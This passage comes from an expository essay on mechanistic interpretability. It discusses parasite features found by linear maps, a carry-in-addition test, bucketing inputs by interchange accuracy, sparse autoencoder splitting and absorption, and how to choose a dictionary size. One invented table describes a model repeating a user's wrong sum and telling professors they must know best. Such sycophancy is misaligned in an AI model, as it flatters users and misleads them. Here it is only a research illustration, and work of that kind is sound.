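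Some networks clearly do use other formats. Researchers trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks store each symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern instead of its direction. A rotation can't isolate information stored this way. Other reported exceptions are less serious. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

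A more damaging result is that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed. For example, no competent model of English follows a rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". But a model may well have one direction in its activations that separates men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

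Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The model says "is" when the second coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive, and the second coordinate is −1 for every sentence with a singular subject. A linear map can stretch the first coordinate threefold, so that "man" gives (−3, −1) and "woman" gives (3, −1). We then copy the *sum* of the coordinates from the woman's sentence into the man's and keep the man's difference (first minus second). The sum becomes 2 and the difference stays at −2, so the new coordinates are (0, 2) and the model says "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −4), and the model says "is". Both swaps match the absurd rule that gender determines the verb, although gender has no influence on the verb when the model runs normally. Without the stretch, the first swap would give (0, 0), on the border between "is" and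 "are", which suggests why pure rotations are less likely to produce such false matches.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map can always produce such a feature if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model pythia-1b, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the absurd rule appear to hold.

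The next test used a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If a model does the same, replacing its carry value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1 percent of such sums right. The more flexible map found one, and its swaps worked on test problems not used in training.

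Further tests undermined the finding. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. The corresponding directions lined up for a variable the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. When the team deleted both dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8 percent of the sums right, compared with about 99.1 percent after deleting random dimensions. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model adds without those two dimensions. The same map could also make the carry signal change the answer by numbers other than ten, which no method of addition would do.

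This weakens both defenses, because the map was linear and predicted the results of swaps on unseen sums. Restricting the map is still sensible, since it rules out lookup tables. But a researcher who finds a plausible variable with a linear map should also test the effect of deleting that variable and check whether a linear map "finds" an implausible one just as easily.

### Finding a distinction the hypothesis left out

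A low or middling interchange accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the proposed variable might be absent or might describe only some of the inputs. Li and colleagues offer a way to tell in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026). They sort inputs into buckets according to whether swaps between them work as the hypothesis predicts, then look for what distinguishes the buckets.

They demonstrate it on a logic task with a known answer. The prompt ends with six symbols, and three facts about them matter:

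- P: the third and fifth symbols differ.
- Q: the first and sixth symbols differ.
- R: the second and fourth symbols are the same.

The right answer is "true" if P and Q both hold or if R holds. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Choose a task the model can do.* Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, until it got 99.7 percent of test cases right. They kept only the inputs it answered correctly, so that later failures would reflect the hypothesis and not the model's mistakes.
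2. *Find a candidate location for a variable.* They deliberately started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. Distributed alignment search found the answer almost perfectly at the last position in the prompt. At an earlier position, in layer 7, it found a partial match with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78.
3. *Sort the inputs.* They connected two inputs if swapping this part of the activations between them gave the predicted result in both directions. They then searched for groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs were connected. Two buckets emerged. "P and Q" was false throughout one and true throughout the other.
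4. *Check that the division generalizes.* They trained one classifier on the truth values of P, Q and R, and another on features from a sparse autoencoder. Both predicted which bucket new inputs belonged to, and they mostly agreed.

The result makes sense if the earlier location stores only R. When "P and Q" is false, R alone determines the answer, so swapping R looks just like swapping the answer. When it is true, the answer is "true" whatever R is. Trouble arises only when the base and source come from different buckets. If P, Q and R are each true half the time, independently, we can work out the expected accuracy:

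| "P and Q" in base and source | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 9/16 | 100% |
| True in both | 1/16 | 100% |
| True in only one | 6/16 | 50% |

The total is 10/16 + 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. So the 0.78 that looked like a mediocre match was nearly a perfect match for a different variable.

Li and colleagues then made "P and Q" a variable and repeated the procedure. The search found it almost perfectly at one location and partially at an earlier one. When they sorted the inputs by the results of swaps at the earlier location, the groups differed in whether P was true. Starting from a hypothesis with only the final answer, they had recovered the steps that combine P with Q and then combine the result with R. They conclude that the model uses this method rather than the equivalent one of computing "P or R" and "Q or R"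 and checking that both are true. The model's answers can't show which method it uses, because both methods always give the same answer. The conclusion would be stronger if a search for "P or R", with the same restrictions on the map, found nothing.

The method still needs a person to supply the task and the hypothesis and to interpret the buckets. In the logic task, Li and colleagues already knew that P, Q and R were the facts to check.

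Two other tasks had less obvious answers. In one, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and has to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the name by remembering the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of pairs of inputs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand. A classifier that used only the position picked out a bucket with 90 percent interchange accuracy. One based on sparse autoencoder features reached 98 percent, so the features evidently captured something relevant besides the position.

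The other task concerned the languages spoken in different cities. A linear map meant to isolate "language" in Llama-3.1-8B had an interchange accuracy of only 14.3 percent. The procedure found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98 percent accuracy, and a remainder where the hypothesis mostly failed. Li and colleagues describe the map as highly faithful within those two buckets, but that seems too generous. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, the hypothesis predicts that swapping the language will change nothing, so even a map that isolated nothing would pass. The bucket in which "P and Q" is true has the same weakness, since every answer in it is "true". The bucket of list positions avoids this problem, because moving from the first statement to the last has to change the name the model gives.

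## Whether learned features supply a natural grain

All of these swaps test a hypothesis that a researcher supplied. A sparse autoencoder, which Li and colleagues used to help describe their buckets, produces candidate variables without such a hypothesis. It learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. If each model had one correct dictionary, that dictionary would determine the level of detail at which to describe the model's internal states.

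### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons make poor variables because many respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. Sparse autoencoders instead learn directions in the activation space, and can learn many more of them than there are neurons.

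Let x be the activations at one place in the model for one word. An encoder turns x into a list f with one entry per feature, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The decoder holds one direction for each feature, and it adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to how active they are. Training minimizes

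‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active or their activations get stronger, and λ sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name each one after training by reading the texts on which it is active.

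The names given to learned features can be very clear. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a dictionary of 34 million features that a team at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Some researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's "true features".

### Are the features complete and atomic?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their main tests used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all for the same layer of GPT-2 small.

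One test of a dictionary's completeness stitches features from a larger dictionary into it. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something, and if the error rises, the combined dictionary is counting the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, and features like these tended to lower the error. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

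"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the list may leave out much of the Einstein direction.

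Large dictionaries contain compound features because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so once the dictionary is large enough, the penalty favors a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

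Both tests rely on reconstruction error and similarity between directions. Leask and colleagues did not change individual features in either test to see how GPT-2's output changed. They did intervene on all the features at once, by replacing the model's activations with the whole reconstruction. On a scale where deleting the activations scores 0 percent and leaving them alone scores 100, the smallest dictionary preserved 91.5 percent of the model's ability to predict text and the largest preserved 98.0 percent. The study is therefore strong evidence that no single dictionary size gives the correct summary of the activations, but it does not show whether GPT-2's later layers use "Einstein" as one unit or as several.

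### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate features for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

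*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to a sparsity penalty that is computed on one text at a time. Suppose 100 texts contain a general feature at strength 1, and ten of them also contain a specific feature at strength 1, in a perpendicular direction. The dictionary can keep the two features separate, or it can point the specific feature halfway between the two directions, so that this feature by itself represents each of the ten texts at strength √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is equally good either way.

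| | Sum of all activations | Cost across the 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept apart | 100 + 10 = 110 | √100 + √10 = 13.2 |
| General feature absorbed | 90 + 14.1 = 104.1 | √90 + √20 = 14.0 |

Ordinary training reduces the quantity in the middle column, so it favors absorption. The quantity in the right-hand column is based on the square root of the sum of each feature's squared activations over all the texts, and it is lower when the features are kept apart. Jin and colleagues add a penalty of this kind for each feature and its nearest neighbor in direction, weighted by how closely the two align so that it doesn't affect unrelated features.

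On the model Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features, Jin and colleagues' new penalty led to the least splitting and absorption among the methods that kept reconstruction intact. Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, had less of both but reconstructed the activations worse. Their intervention tests of the penalty had mixed results. It made little difference in a test that swaps feature values between inputs to see whether the features control a single attribute, such as a city's continent. It beat ordinary training in two tests that remove or alter selected features to produce a targeted change.

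Even features with clear names commonly fail to activate on texts that resemble their examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling the ones on which a feature was active, then checked whether the feature was active on those too. In a dictionary of about a million features, 82 of 1,347 easily interpretable features were active on half of the new texts or fewer. On average, features in larger dictionaries were active on a smaller share of the new texts. Human judges found 79 percent of the failed texts they checked indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent of additional real examples, so the quality of the generated texts does not explain the failures.

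A feature is a poor causal variable if it stays inactive on some texts that have the property it is named for, even if the name is accurate whenever the feature is active. An experimenter who compares active with inactive cases is then comparing texts that have the property with a mix of texts that have it and texts that lack it.

### When two features count as the same

To tell whether two dictionaries agree, researchers need a standard for matching their features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three: whether the features have similar directions, whether they are active on the same texts, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. They prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or always be active together and have perpendicular directions.

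Suvorikova and colleagues' method allows partial matches between the features of two dictionaries. It takes each feature's share of the total squared activation and distributes it among the features of the other dictionary in the way that minimizes total dissimilarity. In two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points, one feature from each was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, the method assigned 98.75 percent of the first feature's share to the second feature, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second feature's share. The experiments measured similarity by shared activity, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that these percentages don't establish that the features affect the model's output equally.

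Even their causal standard doesn't test proportionality, because it compares the effects of removing each feature on the same text. Suppose "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", and no text activates both. On any text, removing at least one of them has no effect, so their causal similarity is exactly zero. Yet both might make the model show its working to the same degree. To decide whether the split matters for that behavior, we have to compare the effect of "algebra" on algebra texts with the effect of "geometry" on geometry texts.

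### Which dictionary size fits a behavior?

Suppose a small dictionary for the example model has a feature for "the user states the sum as their own belief", and a larger one splits it into one feature for professors and one for everyone else. The rates below are invented and cover two behaviors.

| Behavior | Professor's own belief | Another user's own belief | Someone else's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
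| Repeats the wrong sum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tells the user they must know best | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the first behavior, the small dictionary has the right grain, because switching off either half of the split feature lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.1. For the second, the small dictionary's feature is too coarse. Switching it off lowers the rate by 0.5 if the user is a professor and doesn't change it otherwise, so it has no single effect. The larger dictionary's professor feature has the right grain.

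A researcher can look for the right dictionary size by experiment. At each size, she changes one feature at a time and records the behavior. If a feature's effect depends on which of the texts that activate it she uses, the dictionary is too coarse for that behavior. If several features have the same effect, the dictionary is finer than the behavior requires. The right size depends on the behavior, just as the causal partition depends on the outcome, so she may need dictionaries of different sizes to study one model.

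### Plural nouns and plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov came close to this experiment in their study of how models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, a model with six layers, and used pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They scored the model's preference for singular verbs over 367 pairs of verb forms. Then they gave a feature on "dogs" the value it has on "dog" and calculated how much of the gap between the two prompts this closed:

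strength = (score after the change − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model chose verbs as if the noun were singular. The experiment also included the opposite change, from singular to plural. The table covers features of the models' initial representation of each word, on prompts like these.

| Model | Number features found | Strongest feature, plural to singular | Same feature, singular to plural |
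|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

These are interventions on individual features with a measured effect on behavior, so they are good evidence that the features influence the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. The lopsided effects support this in Pythia and Gemma but not in Llama. A better argument for their conclusion is that nearly all the number features they found in these representations were active on plural nouns.

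Verb agreement only requires telling singular from plural, but Pythia's dictionary also divides plurals by meaning. One feature is most active on people and occupations, another on objects such as lamps and balloons, and a third on words to do with art, religion and communication. These differences are irrelevant to choosing "are", as the shade of red is to Sophie the pigeon. The divisions also overlap. If each noun activated only one of the eight features, their average strengths would add up to about 1 at most, but they add up to 3.6, so several must be active on the same noun, with overlapping effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split features that should have been one.

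Finding the best grain would require systematically varying the dictionary size within a model, which the experiments did not do. The larger models had fewer number features despite their larger dictionaries, but since both the model and the dictionary changed, we can't tell which was responsible.

Other results show how an intervention can mislead. Raising one feature in Pythia's fifth layer on the last word of a prompt strongly shifted the model toward plural verbs. But in ordinary runs on prompts like "The men that the dog sees", where the next verb must agree with "men", the feature's value depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural. So the feature can produce plural verbs, but it doesn't explain the ones Pythia produces there. A different feature passed a more demanding test. It carries the plural of "boys" forward in "The boys that the mother", where the next verb should agree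 with "mother". Removing it raised the model's preference for singular verbs, so it was contributing to the model's mistakes in ordinary runs.

The study also suggests that autoencoders can reconstruct a model's signals well without finding features that affect its behavior more than random directions do. The autoencoders did exceptionally well at reconstructing the signals that determine which earlier words the model draws on. But when Solinsky and Pakhomov removed each of 1,024 such features in turn, 11.04 percent of the removals weakened the link between plural nouns and plural verbs by more than half, compared with 11.62 percent for random directions. Autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of an untrained copy of Pythia about as well as those of the trained model.

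### A size for each task, or a different unit

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task, or looking for canonical units by other means. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task. When the task is to explain a behavior, researchers can use proportionality to choose the size. A researcher who tries many sizes should test her choice on new prompts.

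A researcher could train one very large dictionary and merge its features as each behavior requires. Merging would undo feature splitting, but absorption makes this approach impractical, because recovering "starts with S" would require finding every word-specific feature that had absorbed part of that general feature.

The search for a different unit is less developed. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest training autoencoders on the changes that a model's training makes to its activations, which might isolate features that matter to behavior, but they haven't tried it. Steering by difference in means doesn't identify natural units, because it returns one direction for whatever label the researcher chooses. The search also has to restrict the form of the units, since a sufficiently flexible map can find any variable in any network that solves the task.

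In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that handles new cases well has learned some structure, and that this structure is an implicit explanation of its behavior. An account of the network is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its final result matching the network's outputs. This gives researchers a target that doesn't depend on their task. But researchers still have to choose a measure of how close the match is, and the approach assumes that people can understand what networks learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi present as a conjecture.

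They also connect understanding with compression. On their view, a good explanation is shorter than the data and lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. Brevity could help us choose a dictionary size, provided that we count everything the explanation needs. Naming one feature in a dictionary of n takes log₂ n bits, so we can use the figures from Leask and colleagues to estimate how many bits it takes to list the features active on one word.

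| Features in the dictionary | Average number active | Bits to name them | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 337 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 491 | 1.89 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 728 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 features upward, the number of active features hardly changes while the error keeps falling, so a sparsity penalty does little to discourage adding features. The description needed to identify the active features still grows by about half, not counting the description of the dictionary itself. The smallest dictionary gives the shortest description, and the largest gives the most accurate one. As with any lossy description, someone has to decide how much error to accept for a shorter description.

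Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a zip file is shorter than the original but may be no easier to understand. They want explanations to be causal and open to refutation as well as brief. Labeling a feature "starts with S" makes the explanation easy to refute, because the label is wrong if the feature is inactive on the word "short". Listing the exceptions can repair the label, but each one makes the explanation longer.
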